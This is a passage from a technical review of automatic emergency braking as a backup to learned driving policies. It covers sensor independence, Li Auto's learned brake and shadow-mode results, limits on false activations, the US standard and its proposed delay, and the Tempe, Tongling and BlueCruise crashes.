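Kani quotes Mercedes-Benz's chief executive, Ola Källenius, as saying that the CLA's driver assistance contributed to its top rating from Euro NCAP, the European crash-test organisation. The rating covers functions such as emergency braking and lane keeping, so it is evidence that these work well in standard tests, but not that the arbiter chooses correctly between the two stacks.

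### How independent the channels are

Two separate programs can still depend on the same hardware. After a test ride in the CLA, Quartz reported that the car has 10 cameras, 5 radars and 12 ultrasonic sensors. If both stacks rely on the same cameras, glare can affect both, although radar may still detect the obstacle. The number of main processors is unclear. Huang said the car has two NVIDIA Orin chips, while Quartz, reporting Kani's remarks, gives one. If both stacks run on one chip, a fault in it could disable both, leaving only the driver and any emergency brake that runs on other hardware to stop the car.

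NVIDIA's safety report lists dependent failure analysis, a search for common-cause failures, among the company's standard steps. This matters because even a small overlap in failures can make a second channel much less effective. Suppose a policy mishandles one danger in 1,000, and a separate brake misses one in 100 of those. If the failures are independent, one danger in 100,000 leads to a collision. If a tenth of the policy's failures have a cause that also defeats the brake, about one danger in 9,200 leads to a collision, eleven times as many. Halving the brake's other misses would reduce that total by only about 4%, so removing the shared cause would help much more.

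A separate lidar removes some of these causes, including glare on the camera and objects that the policy's network doesn't recognise. But both channels use the same wheel brakes and tyres. On a slippery road that allows only 3 m/s² of deceleration, a car at 30 km/h needs 11.6 m to stop instead of 4.6 m, so both channels will brake too late if they assume a dry road.

A second sensor also can't see through a parked van. If a pedestrian steps out from behind one at 1.5 m/s, 1 m from the car's path, they reach that path in 0.67 s. With the brakes in Pan and colleagues' simulation, a car at 30 km/h needs about 0.83 s of warning to stop, so it can't stop in time even if the monitor reacts instantly. It could stop if it had already slowed to about 21 km/h before reaching the van. The driving policy would have to slow the car that early, or a speed limit would have to apply well before an emergency.

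The arbiter is one more part that can fail, and every channel depends on it. It may choose the wrong channel, switch too late or switch back and forth. Letting a separate brake always override the policy avoids most of these problems, but then only the driver can stop a false activation.

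## Emergency brakes in production cars: how often they act, fail and brake wrongly

Nearly all the road evidence on emergency braking comes from production cars with human drivers, so it shows how well emergency braking backs up a person rather than a neural network. It is still the only evidence large enough to measure rare events such as false activations. Li Auto, a Chinese carmaker, reports more than 100 valid activations for every false one over 10 million km, but it hasn't published the number of activations.

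### Li Auto's learned brake

Emergency brakes have traditionally followed hand-written rules, such as a limit on time to collision. *Scaling Learning-based AEB with Massive Unlabeled Data* (Wang, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) describes a brake in which a small neural network decides when to act. The network receives the position, speed, acceleration and heading of the car and of every road user that the car's perception software is tracking, over the last 60 frames (about three seconds). It doesn't receive camera images. It runs 20 times a second and outputs the probability that the car should brake now.

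Training such a network requires examples that people have labelled, and labelling is expensive. Li Auto had labels for about 10,000 events, which yield about a million short windows of driving. Its customers' cars also record huge amounts of ordinary driving that nobody has labelled. To use both, the team trained two networks, a teacher and a student, in a repeating loop:

1. The teacher labels a batch of unlabelled windows as dangerous or harmless.
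2. The student trains on those labels.
3. The software measures whether this made the student better or worse on the windows that people had labelled, and adjusts the teacher accordingly.

The loop can amplify its own mistakes. If the teacher labels a type of harmless scene as dangerous, the student learns to brake there, and the human labels may contain too few ordinary scenes to reveal the error. Wang and colleagues took two main precautions. They moved about 70,000 labelled windows that a first network had got wrong into the unlabelled pool, because annotators often disagree about exactly when braking becomes necessary. They also discarded any teacher label that marked a window as dangerous with more than 90% confidence while the TTC was above 10 s, and penalised the teacher for producing it. A hand-written rule therefore still limits what the network can learn, but only during training.

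The team compared several versions in simulation, on 2,000 accident scenes and 6,000 harmless scenes chosen to trigger needless braking. The safety score gives full marks for avoiding a collision and partial marks for slowing the car before impact. The comfort score falls by the fraction of the car's speed lost to needless braking. No scene can lose more than its full marks, so the comfort score also gives the minimum number of scenes with a false activation.

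| Version | Safety score | Comfort score | Harmless scenes with braking, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li Auto's production rules | 47.5 | 96.2 | 226 |
| Network trained on labelled data only | 47.9 | 92.7 | 438 |
| Teacher and student, no precautions | 62.4 | 81.7 | 1,097 |
| Full method | 67.8 | 97.7 | 140 |

Without the precautions, the loop made the brake better at preventing crashes but much more likely to act when there was no danger. With them, it did better than the production rules on both measures. These versions used 100 million unlabelled windows. The version Li Auto installed in customers' cars used a billion and had an even higher safety score.

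### Ten million kilometres in shadow mode

Li Auto first ran the network in shadow mode, in which the software logs each decision to brake but doesn't operate the brakes. Over the first 10 million km, staff reviewed every logged activation by hand, and a team of emergency-braking specialists checked the results independently. Valid activations outnumbered false ones by more than 100 to 1, so precision was above 99%.

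Wang and colleagues don't give the number of activations, so the false-activation rate per kilometre is uncertain. Their formula never divides by less than one, so a ratio above 100 means that there were more than 100 valid activations, or at least one every 100,000 km. Beyond that, the ratio fits very different rates:

| Valid activations in 10 million km | Distance per valid activation | Most false activations the ratio allows | Distance per false activation |
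|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 99,000 km | 1 | 10 million km |
| 1,000 | 10,000 km | 9 | 1.1 million km |
| 10,000 | 1,000 km | 99 | 101,000 km |

Any of these would be far better than GatedVLA's brake, which acted needlessly about once a minute in simulation. The 99% figure for ordinary roads is also impressive given the base-rate problem described for RiskMonitor, if the reviewers judged correctly. It doesn't account for missed activations, because the log contains only the moments when the network signaled for braking.

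Li Auto then allowed the network to brake. Over six months and more than a billion kilometres, the cars drove 35% further per accident than with the rules alone, which means about 26% fewer accidents per kilometre. That is a surprisingly large drop, because the company counts accidents from drivers' reports and impact sensors in the car's body, and these presumably include many that a forward brake can't prevent, such as being hit from behind. Wang and colleagues, who all work for Li Auto, give no accident counts. They also don't explain whether the cars in the comparison drove on similar roads at the same time of year, so some of the improvement may have other causes.

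### Judging an activation when the crash never happened

The 100-to-1 ratio depends on judgements that are hard to verify. In shadow mode, the human driver usually brakes or steers in time, so no collision occurs to confirm that the activation was right.

Betschinske and Peters (2025), in *Improving AEBS Validation Through Objective Intervention Classification Leveraging the Prediction Divergence Principle*, list three meanings that engineers give to a "required" intervention: the driver would have wanted it, the situation was dangerous by some objective measure, or a collision would have happened without it. The same recording can count as a valid activation under one meaning and a false one under another. Wang and colleagues don't specify which meaning their reviewers applied.

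Betschinske and Peters turned the third meaning into a rule that software can apply. The software reconstructs what would have happened if the driver had not reacted. The car follows the path it actually took, but with the acceleration it had when the brake triggered. The other road user moves exactly as recorded. If their outlines overlap, the activation counts as needed.

Suppose a car is moving at a steady 15 m/s when a van crosses 21 m ahead, and the driver brakes. In the reconstruction, the car keeps its speed and reaches the van's path after 1.4 s. The activation was needed if the van was still in the lane at that point, and false if the recording shows that it had cleared the lane after 1.2 s.

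To test the rule, they ran a deliberately simple emergency brake on drone recordings of traffic. It called for partial braking at a time to collision below 1.6 s and full braking below 0.6 s. The table leaves out 108 activations because the recordings ended too early to judge them.

| Type of road | Distance driven by cars | Activations | Distance per activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorways | 35,961 km | 0 | – |
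| Motorway exits | 20,776 km | 14 | 1,484 km |
| Roundabouts | 1,101 km | 66 | 17 km |
| Intersections | 602 km | 169 | 3.6 km |
| University campus | 124 km | 1 | 124 km |

The same brake acted every few kilometres at intersections but never in nearly 36,000 km on motorways. A rate per kilometre therefore means little without a description of the roads. This applies to Li Auto's 10 million km too, since a fleet driven mostly on motorways would log far fewer activations of either kind than one driven mostly in cities.

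Betschinske and Peters excluded another 46 activations, mostly because the recordings might contain errors. Using their rule, they classed 36 of the remaining 204 as needed and 168 as false, so this simple brake had a precision of 18%.

Three people with automotive engineering backgrounds judged the same activations from a bird's-eye replay. All three agreed on the overall answer in 73% of cases. Their agreement score was 0.70, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That is near the bottom of the range researchers usually consider acceptable. On average, their ratings were closer to the rule's results than to each other's. They might have agreed more with a view from the driver's seat.

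The third meaning is weakest when a slight change in acceleration would have prevented the collision, because the driver was probably about to slow down anyway. In 21 of the 36 activations classed as needed under the rule, at least one of the three was neutral or disagreed. In 18 of those 21, the car was still accelerating or had only just begun to brake, and a change in acceleration of much less than 1 m/s² would have prevented the collision.

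However, the rule counts an activation as false even if the car would have passed a cyclist with only 10 cm to spare. This strictness is deliberate, because the method is meant to show that false activations are rare and so shouldn't hide any. Many people would want the car to brake for that cyclist. If Li Auto's reviewers counted such activations as valid, the strict rule would give a ratio lower than 100 to 1.

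Human reviewers can also miss a false activation that a rule comparing predictions with outcomes would catch. A brake sometimes reacts to an object that isn't there. If the scene looks dangerous for another reason, a reviewer who can't see what triggered the brake may judge the activation justified.

### How rare false braking has to be

The international standard ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but misjudges the situation, offers one way to set a limit on false activations. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard's example for emergency brakes. Sudden braking can cause a collision from behind that neither driver can avoid. An emergency brake is supposed to prevent rear-end collisions, so its false activations should be no more frequent than the rear-end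 collisions that human drivers cause.

The limit comes from the average distance that human drivers travel between rear-end collisions, which is the distance all vehicles drive in a year divided by the number of these collisions. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, reports in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) that police recorded nearly 2.2 million rear-end crashes involving light vehicles in 2019. Assuming that US vehicles cover about 5 trillion km a year, the average is about 2.3 million km.

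A carmaker also has to show that its brake meets the limit. If the test allows no false activations at all, the necessary distance is

test distance = −ln(*α*) × *B*

where *α* is the accepted risk that a brake worse than the limit passes by luck. With *α* at 5%, this is three times *B*, or about 7 million km.

Li Auto's shadow-mode test was long enough to pass by this measure, but only if the reviewers found no false activations, and the published ratio doesn't show whether they found any. If a false activation occurs, engineers have to start a new test, because continuing to drive until the average looks better would raise the chance of passing a bad brake. A learned brake that changes with every round of training would presumably need a new test after each round.

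A large carmaker such as Li Auto, whose fleet averaged more than 5 million km a day, could cover 7 million km in less than two days. A small carmaker with fifty test cars, each driving 400 km a day, would need almost a year.

The limit is stricter than necessary in one respect, because most false activations don't cause a crash. Betschinske and colleagues describe how engineers can correct for this by estimating the probability of each step between the braking and the harm. In an invented example, another vehicle is close enough behind to be at risk in one false activation out of five, and its driver fails to avoid the car in one of ten such cases, so one false activation in 50 causes a crash. The acceptable rate of false activations then rises to one per 46,000 km, and the test distance falls to about 140,000 km. But both fractions depend on how hard and how long the car brakes, and any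 error in them carries over to the limit.

In another respect the limit is too lenient. Production brakes prevent only about half of rear-end crashes, according to estimates that NHTSA cites. If false activations caused as many rear-end crashes as human drivers did without the brake, the total would be 50% higher than before, because half of the original crashes would still happen. To prevent more rear-end crashes than it causes, the brake must cause fewer than half as many as human drivers do without it. Betschinske and colleagues suggest correcting the limit for this as well.

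### Two production cars on a test track

A false activation rate is informative only alongside evidence that the brake acts when it should. *Will it stop?* (Cellina, Donà and colleagues, 2026), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reports tests in March 2026 in which two recent production cars were driven at a stationary dummy vehicle on a Dutch test track. In some runs, a safety driver controlled the speed and left the stopping to the emergency brake. In others, adaptive cruise control (ACC), which holds a set speed and keeps its distance from the vehicle ahead, controlled the speed.

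A run counted as successful if the car stopped before the dummy without help. If the car had not reacted by the last moment when steering away was still safe, the safety driver steered away. In a failed run, the brake might therefore still have acted later and reduced the speed of an impact.

| Test | Emergency brake runs | ACC runs |
|---|---|---|
| Stationary dummy, standard conditions | 23 | 26 |
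| Stationary dummy, offset to one side or at night | 17 | 30 |
| Vehicle ahead changes lane and reveals the dummy | 9 | 18 |

Under standard conditions, the emergency brake stopped the car every time below 40 km/h. Above that speed it stopped the car less consistently, with a couple of successes between 60 and 80 km/h. Adaptive cruise control (ACC) almost always stopped the car, with some failures at 80 km/h and above.

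The 40 km/h boundary matches UN Regulation 152, which applies to these brakes. According to Cellina and colleagues, the regulation requires a car to avoid a stationary vehicle at speeds up to 40 km/h. Above that, up to 60 km/h, the car only has to reduce the severity of the collision.

Adaptive cruise control (ACC) also braked earlier and more gently than the emergency brake. It began to slow the car at widely varying distances, in a few runs at a time to collision (TTC) above 3.6 s, and braked harder than 5 m/s² mainly at a TTC of around 1 s. The emergency brake acted at shorter TTCs and went from light to hard braking almost immediately. It sounded a warning about a second before braking. Lao Siji's continuous speed limit and GatedVLA's brake differ in much the same way.

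By the earlier stopping-distance formula, a car with full braking has to react at a TTC of 1.1 s to stop in time from 40 km/h, 1.4 s from 60 km/h and 1.8 s from 80 km/h. A brake that always acts at about 1.1 s will therefore stop the car in time from 40 km/h, but not from 60 or 80 km/h.

However, the tests don't show a statistically significant effect of speed. In 20 emergency brake runs at up to 70 km/h, 4 failed. The estimated odds of failure rose by 3.9% for each extra 1 km/h, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a 5.9% fall to a 14.7% rise. Over 20 km/h, this range compounds to between a 70% fall in the odds and a fifteenfold rise. Cellina and colleagues warn that their result shouldn't count as evidence that speed has no effect, and tests with only four failures could hardly have settled the question either way.

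The failed and successful runs differed more clearly in how steadily the driver approached the dummy. Between 100 m and 20 m before it, the speed varied about six times as much in 5 failed runs as in 7 successful ones. The researchers suspect that the cars registered the changes in speed as a sign that the driver was already reacting, and therefore withheld braking. Steering can have the same effect, so the drivers were told to steer as little as possible. The sample is tiny, shows only an association, and pools two car models that may behave quite differently.

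### Crashes prevented on the road

Field studies measure how much difference emergency brakes make in everyday driving, which track tests can't do. The most widely cited come from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by US car insurers. NHTSA cites IIHS estimates that cars with an emergency brake have 50% fewer front-to-rear crashes, and that brakes able to detect pedestrians reduce pedestrian crashes by 25% to 27%. A 2025 IIHS report that Wang and colleagues cite also gives a 50% reduction in rear-end crashes, and a 56% reduction in rear-end injuries.

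These figures include some crashes that the driver, rather than the automatic brake, prevented. NHTSA uses "AEB" to mean a system that combines automatic braking with a collision warning and extra force when the driver brakes too weakly. If a driver looks up at the warning and stops in time, the avoided crash counts towards the 50%.

Emergency braking helps pedestrians mainly in daylight, according to the 2022 IIHS summary *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes – but not in the dark*. This is a serious gap because 77% of pedestrians killed in the United States die in the dark, according to NHTSA. Braking can still help when it comes too late to avoid hitting the pedestrian. A Japanese study cited by Wang and colleagues found 20% lower odds of death or serious injury in pedestrian collisions when the car had an emergency brake.

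The averages also combine strong and weak systems. In 2016, 20 carmakers promised IIHS and NHTSA to fit emergency brakes to at least 95% of their US cars and light trucks, and IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that they have now done so for the heaviest models too. But the commitment only requires a brake to cut the car's speed by 10 mph (16 km/h) in one of two tests, at 12 and 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both, so a car can pass and still hit the target at 15 mph in the faster test. Many current brakes do much better, although in 2022, when about 90% of new cars had some form of emergency brake, only about 65% passed NHTSA's own, more demanding vehicle test.

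### What the US standard requires

The new US standard requires far more than the voluntary commitment. The regulation, published online in the eCFR as *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, covers passenger cars and other vehicles of up to 4,536 kg. It sets separate requirements for the speeds at which the brake must operate and the speeds at which the car must avoid any contact in a track test.

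| Target | Brake must operate at | Speeds in the no-contact tests |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped vehicle | 10–145 km/h | 10–80 km/h unaided, 70–100 km/h if the driver also brakes |
| Vehicle moving at 20 km/h | 10–145 km/h | 40–80 km/h unaided, 70–100 km/h if the driver also brakes |
| Vehicle 12–40 m ahead that brakes at 0.3–0.5 g | 10–145 km/h | Both vehicles at 50 or 80 km/h, with and without the driver braking |
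| Pedestrian | 10–73 km/h | No contact with an adult or child dummy, in daylight or darkness |

The car must avoid a stopped vehicle unaided at up to 80 km/h, twice the speed at which the UN regulation requires avoidance, so it needs about four times the braking distance. In the test with a braking vehicle, both vehicles may be travelling at 80 km/h, 12 m apart, when the one in front brakes at 0.5 g. A car that can decelerate at 8 m/s² must then be braking fully within about 1.4 s to avoid contact.

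The standard also limits false activations, but only in track tests. In one test, the car drives over a steel plate like those road crews lay across trenches, which the brake's sensors could misread. The brake must not add 0.25 g or more to the deceleration from the driver's own braking. The standard sets no limit on how often a brake may act wrongly on the road, so it has nothing comparable to the ISO calculation.

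The tests are also easier than real driving because the track is dry, the sensors are clean, and the tests with vehicle targets take place in daylight. On the road, the system must warn the driver if dirt or a fault prevents it from meeting the standard. Carmakers generally may not provide a switch that turns off automatic emergency braking, with exceptions for police vehicles, towing and some off-road driving.

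### The proposed delay to 2031

As of December 2026, carmakers have to comply with NHTSA's automatic emergency braking mandate by 1 September 2029. The agency's press release of 24 November, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, announces a proposed rule that would move the deadline to 1 September 2031, and from 2030 to 2032 for small manufacturers and companies that finish or modify vehicles. IIHS also wrote on 2 December that the agency was seeking an extension. The 2029 deadline stands until NHTSA adopts a final rule. The public has 60 days to comment once the proposal appears in the Federal Register.

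NHTSA argues that the technology has improved less than it expected. In preliminary tests, 2025 model-year cars had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. The agency wants to give carmakers time to fix this before they must meet the requirements. The proposal would also clarify how closely a test car must keep to its set speed, and add procedures for checking that an emergency braking system detects its own faults.

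Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) calls the delay unnecessary and dangerous. The group, an alliance of consumer, medical and safety organisations and insurers, points out that the original rule gave carmakers more than five years and that 90% of new cars already have some form of emergency brake. It also finds it odd that the government is delaying the standard while speeding up approval of self-driving cars, which depend on automatic braking.

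The US car industry's main association asked NHTSA to reconsider FMVSS 127 in 2024 and won only minor changes (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026, *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*). Its president predicted that the rule would "frustrate drivers" and make cars more expensive without really improving safety. The association challenged the rule in court in January 2025, and the case has been on hold since that February.

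A brake can count toward the 90% and still fall far short of stopping unaided from 80 km/h, so the figure doesn't show that carmakers could easily meet the standard. The Joint Research Centre's results fit NHTSA's account of the difficulty, although they cover only two cars. NHTSA expects the standard to save at least 362 lives and prevent or lessen 24,321 injuries a year, so by its estimate a delay would mean more deaths and injuries, even if the engineering problem is genuine.

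The agency is also asking for data on false activations and the risks of unexpected braking, which suggests that even the regulator lacks a reliable figure for how often production cars brake wrongly.

### When a learned policy replaces the driver

A missed activation is more likely to end in a crash when a learned policy is driving. A human driver usually deals with a hazard that the brake has missed, so a carmaker can reasonably set a production brake to act only when braking is almost certainly needed. A learned policy that has failed to slow down may never do so, which favours a more sensitive brake, despite more false activations.

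The warning also loses most of its value, because a learned policy doesn't respond to a sound. The warning contributes to the 50% reduction in rear-end crashes, and the US tests above 80 km/h depend on the driver pressing the brake pedal one second after it starts. Engineers could feed the warning into the policy or its speed controller. Otherwise the automatic braking has to prevent the crash alone, and the standard doesn't require it to stop a car unaided from more than 80 km/h.

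A learned policy could also prevent the emergency brake from acting by accident. Production brakes may not activate when steering or changes in speed suggest that the driver is reacting. A policy adjusts steering and speed constantly, even when it hasn't detected the obstacle, so a factory brake that mistakes those commands for a human driver's may stay inactive when it is needed. The steadier approach under ACC in the track tests shows that automated driving doesn't have to cause this problem, but the brake system needs to distinguish the policy's commands from a human's.

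A learned policy is also more likely than a distracted person to fail for the same reason as the emergency brake. If a policy used the same list of tracked road users as Li Auto's network, both would overlook any road user missing from it. The 50% reduction could therefore be smaller with a learned policy, but it could be larger if the policy detects obstacles reliably and plans badly, as UniAD often did in NeuroNCAP.

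False activation rates also depend on who or what is driving. A policy that brakes later than most people, or passes closer to parked cars, will trigger the same emergency brake more often, and fewer of those activations may be clearly right or wrong. To measure this, a carmaker could run the brake in shadow mode, logging every decision without acting on it, while the policy drives under human supervision. It could then count valid, false and missed activations separately for motorways and city streets.

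## Four crashes in which emergency braking did not prevent the collision

Emergency braking failed to prevent these crashes for different reasons. In Tempe, Arizona, Uber had switched off the car's factory emergency brake and built a delay into its own. Near Tongling in China, a Xiaomi SU7 hit a concrete barrier, which its emergency brake was probably not built to respond to. Fords in San Antonio and Philadelphia hit stationary cars at motorway speed because their detection confidence never reached the level needed to trigger emergency braking. A working emergency brake would probably have prevented the Tempe crash. Whether one could have prevented the others depends on how early the sensors could have detected the obstacles.

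In all three crashes, the system in control failed to slow down in time, and the emergency brake was the last automatic protection. This makes the crashes relevant to learned policies, although none of the cars is known to have used an end-to-end planner.

### Tempe: the pedestrian's changing classification

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated, and its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), includes a second-by-second record of the software's output.

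Uber's software used a lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras. It classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", predicted where the object would go, and planned the car's movement around it. The classifier was probably a neural network, although the NTSB doesn't specify which parts Uber had trained on data. The steps that mattered most in this crash followed fixed rules.

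The software's predicted path for an object depended on the object's class. It generally predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane, and that an "other" object would stay where it was. It could predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk only if it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian, which it never did here. It also discarded an object's earlier positions whenever the class changed, so it kept losing the evidence that she was walking towards the car's lane.

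| Seconds before impact | Car's speed | Classification | Predicted path or action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 71 km/h | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 72 km/h | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 72 km/h | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 72 km/h | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 72 km/h | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
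| 2.6 | 72 km/h | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 72 km/h | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 70 km/h | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; the software plans to pass on the right |
| 1.2 | 70 km/h | Bicycle | In the car's path; the software suppresses braking |
| 0.2 | 65 km/h | Bicycle | Suppression ends; an alert sounds and the software plans a gentle slowdown |
| 0.02 | 63 km/h | – | The operator turns the steering wheel |

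The car lost some speed before the impact only because it was approaching a planned right turn.

The sensors detected her early enough for the car to stop. At 2.5 s before impact, the car was about 47 m away and the sensors had been detecting her for three seconds. Software that kept her earlier positions could probably have predicted by then that she would enter the lane. Uber limited automatic braking to 7 m/s² and let it increase by only 5 m/s² each second, so full braking took 1.4 s to develop. Even with those limits, the car could have stopped in about 42 m.

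### One second without braking

Uber's software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than those limits allowed. It then suppressed braking for one second, which Uber called action suppression. During that second, the software checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path, and the human operator could take over. The software did not alert the operator when the second began.

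Uber told the NTSB that it had added the delay because false alarms could cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres. In the 18 months before the crash, other vehicles rear-ended Uber's test cars 25 times while the test cars were driving themselves, though the NTSB doesn't report how many of those collisions followed needless braking.

If the danger remained after one second, the software braked as hard as its limits allowed, but only if that would still prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed the car gently, instead of braking hard to reduce the speed of the impact.

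Together, these rules could prevent hard braking in the situations that needed it most. At 20 m/s, a stationary obstacle 28 m away requires a deceleration of just over 7 m/s², which counts as an emergency. After a second without braking, the obstacle is 8 m away and stopping would require 25 m/s², so the software would choose the gentle slowdown.

In Tempe, however, the delay was not the main reason for the collision, and avoiding the crash required an earlier prediction. When the software recognised the emergency, the car was only about 21 m from the pedestrian. If it had started braking at once under Uber's limits, it would still have hit her at about 57 km/h instead of 63, because the braking would have built up slowly. With the faster build-up that Uber adopted after the crash, the impact speed would have been about 40 km/h, with 40% of the energy of the actual impact. Even at 0.92 g,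 the braking that police calculated the car could achieve on that road, stopping would have taken nearly the whole 21 m with no delay.

### What the factory brake would have done

The XC90 came with Volvo's own emergency brake, City Safety, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists. Uber's system switched it off whenever the car drove itself. Uber and Volvo told the NTSB this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and because the car's brake module could not prioritise between the two systems' braking commands.

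After the crash, Volvo simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's walking speed and angle. City Safety would have warned the operator 2.5 s and started braking 1.4 s before impact. In 17 variations, it slowed the car enough for the pedestrian to walk clear, and in the other three it cut the impact speed to below 10 mph (16 km/h).

These are a manufacturer's results for its own product, and they assume ideal sensors. The car was also travelling at about 70 km/h, the upper limit of City Safety's pedestrian function. But Thatcham Research, a British organisation, independently recreated the crash on a test track with a standard XC90 and a moving dummy. According to the NTSB, the car either avoided the dummy or hit it at a much lower speed. Together, these tests make it likely that the factory brake would have saved the pedestrian's life.

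The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. She was streaming a television programme on her phone and looked down for five of the last six seconds. Uber relied mainly on the operator for protection in an emergency, but it had cut the crew from two people to one a few months earlier. City Safety's warning might have made her look up sooner.

When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it left City Safety on. Uber had fixed the incompatibility by changing its own radars' frequency and working with Volvo on rules for which system's braking command should take priority. It had also removed the one-second delay, allowed hard braking to reduce an impact, and made the software keep an object's history when its class changed. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the revised software started braking more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided the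 collision.

Uber reported no increase in false hard braking after these changes. But it was then testing at no more than 25 mph (40 km/h) on a one-mile loop, so that result doesn't show how often the revised system would have braked unnecessarily at the speed of the Tempe crash.

### Tongling: from assisted driving to impact

On the night of 29 March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 hit a concrete barrier at roadworks on an expressway near Tongling, in Anhui province, and caught fire. Shen reports in *Xiaomi SU7 crash sparks fire, kills three* that the three women in the car, all university students, died and that the city set up a special investigation team. The published timeline comes from Xiaomi's data, not from the investigators.

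The car was using Navigate on Autopilot (NOA), which steers and controls speed on motorways while the driver supervises. The press accounts of Xiaomi's statements don't specify how much of NOA was learned. The roadworks had closed the car's side of the road and diverted traffic onto the opposite carriageway. Wenxuecity's *我曾信任系统,直到它操控着车撞向石墩* (2025), an article on a Chinese-language news site, gives these times:

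- **22:44:24:** NOA warns of an obstacle ahead. The car has been travelling at 116 km/h.
- **22:44:25:** The driver takes over.
- **22:44:26 to 22:44:28:** The car hits the barrier at 97 km/h.

NOA had begun to slow the car when it gave the warning. The driver then braked, but not fully. *小米SU7事故后* (2025), an article in Southern Metropolis Daily (南方都市报), reports that the brake pedal position rose only from 31% to 38%. The car lost 19 km/h over two to four seconds, an average deceleration of 1.3 to 2.6 m/s², which is far less than the brakes could deliver.

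### Objects outside the brake's range

Xiaomi gave an indirect answer when asked whether the emergency brake had activated. According to Yicai Global's *Xiaomi Auto Denies Claims 'Spontaneous Combustion' Caused Fire*, the company described NOA's warning and the driver's takeover, then said that the car's collision avoidance detects other cars, pedestrians and two-wheelers. 南方都市报 reports that the company also listed objects the emergency brake doesn't respond to, including traffic cones, water-filled barriers, stones and animals. Neither list names concrete barriers, but they are clearly more similar to the objects in the second.

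NOA therefore detected an obstacle and began to slow for it, but the car's emergency brake was probably never meant to react to it. Better detection alone would not have triggered the brake, because the brake also had to be allowed to act on what the car had detected.

One likely reason for such a limit is to prevent false activations. Cones and barriers at roadworks often stand close to a car's path, and a car that is about to steer around them can appear to be heading straight for them. GatedVLA's detector has the same gap, since none of its seven classes covers barriers. A lidar monitor such as NeFiMMORE can brake for any large enough object, but the standard SU7 has no lidar. Adding lidar would help only if Xiaomi also let the emergency brake respond to unclassified obstacles.

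The object's class may be only part of the explanation. The driver was already braking in the last moments, and some production systems withhold emergency braking when the driver appears to be reacting. Xiaomi's account doesn't establish whether the object's class, the driver's braking, or both were responsible.

### Whether the SU7 could have stopped

xdplus.cn's *三问小米SU7惨烈车祸* (2025), a Chinese newspaper article, puts the car about 64 m from the barrier when NOA gave its warning. A car at 116 km/h covers that distance in two seconds, the shortest interval that fits Xiaomi's timeline.

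With a delay of 0.4 s and a deceleration of 8 m/s², the SU7 would have needed 78 m to stop. From 64 m away, it would have hit the barrier at about 53 km/h, with 30% of the energy of the actual impact. Xiaomi advertised a stopping distance of 35.5 m from 100 km/h, which implies almost 11 m/s². If the car could brake that hard on this road, it would have stopped about 3 m short of the barrier.

If the impact came four seconds after the warning instead of two, the car was more than 100 m away when the warning came, and braking at even 8 m/s² would have prevented the collision. Full automatic braking at the warning would therefore have made the crash much less severe and might have prevented it. This is uncertain mainly because the timeline gives the moment of impact only to within two seconds.

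Zhang Xiang, an industry representative quoted by 南方都市报, criticised the car for slowing so little and argued that a proper emergency stop takes 30 to 40 m. That is about right from 100 km/h, but from 116 km/h the car would need 48 m even with its advertised braking, plus the distance covered before the brakes take hold. Zhang also complained, with more justification, that investigators and families depend on data that the carmaker selects after a crash. Others in the industry proposed requiring carmakers to upload records of emergency braking and driver takeovers in real time, with a third party holding the data.

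In September 2025, Xiaomi recalled 116,887 SU7s in China. According to OECD's *Xiaomi Recalls Over 116,000 SU7 EVs* (2025), the motorway assistance system, NOA, might not adequately recognise or respond to extreme situations, and Xiaomi would fix this by sending the cars a software update. The recall addresses NOA, so it isn't evidence that the emergency brake now responds to barriers. In March 2026, the Internet Info Agency (2026) reported that Xiaomi had also upgraded the emergency brake in the new-generation SU7.

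### BlueCruise: two impacts with stationary cars

In early 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-Es hit stationary cars at night, and three people died. Both were in the hands-free mode of BlueCruise, which combines adaptive cruise control with lane centring and requires the driver to watch the road. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes how the system combines radar and camera data and when it may brake, but doesn't identify any part of it as a learned driving policy.

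| | San Antonio, 24 February | Philadelphia, 3 March |
|---|---|---|
| Ford's speed | 120 km/h | about 115 km/h |
| Speed limit | 113 km/h | 72 km/h, at roadworks |
| Stationary vehicles | One, in the centre lane | Two, in the left lane |
| Longest possible view of them | about 400 m | about 160 m |
| Ford driver | Looking mostly at the centre screen | Impaired by alcohol and probably using a phone |
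| Deaths | 1 | 2 |

Neither the drivers nor the cars braked or steered to avoid the impact. BlueCruise uses a camera to check that the driver is watching the road, but this protection also failed. In San Antonio, the system warned the driver twice in the last 30 seconds, but a 0.2 s glance at the road was enough to reset its timer. In Philadelphia, the driver was probably holding a phone at the top of the steering wheel, and the camera registered the driver as looking ahead.

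### Why neither the cruise control nor the emergency brake acted

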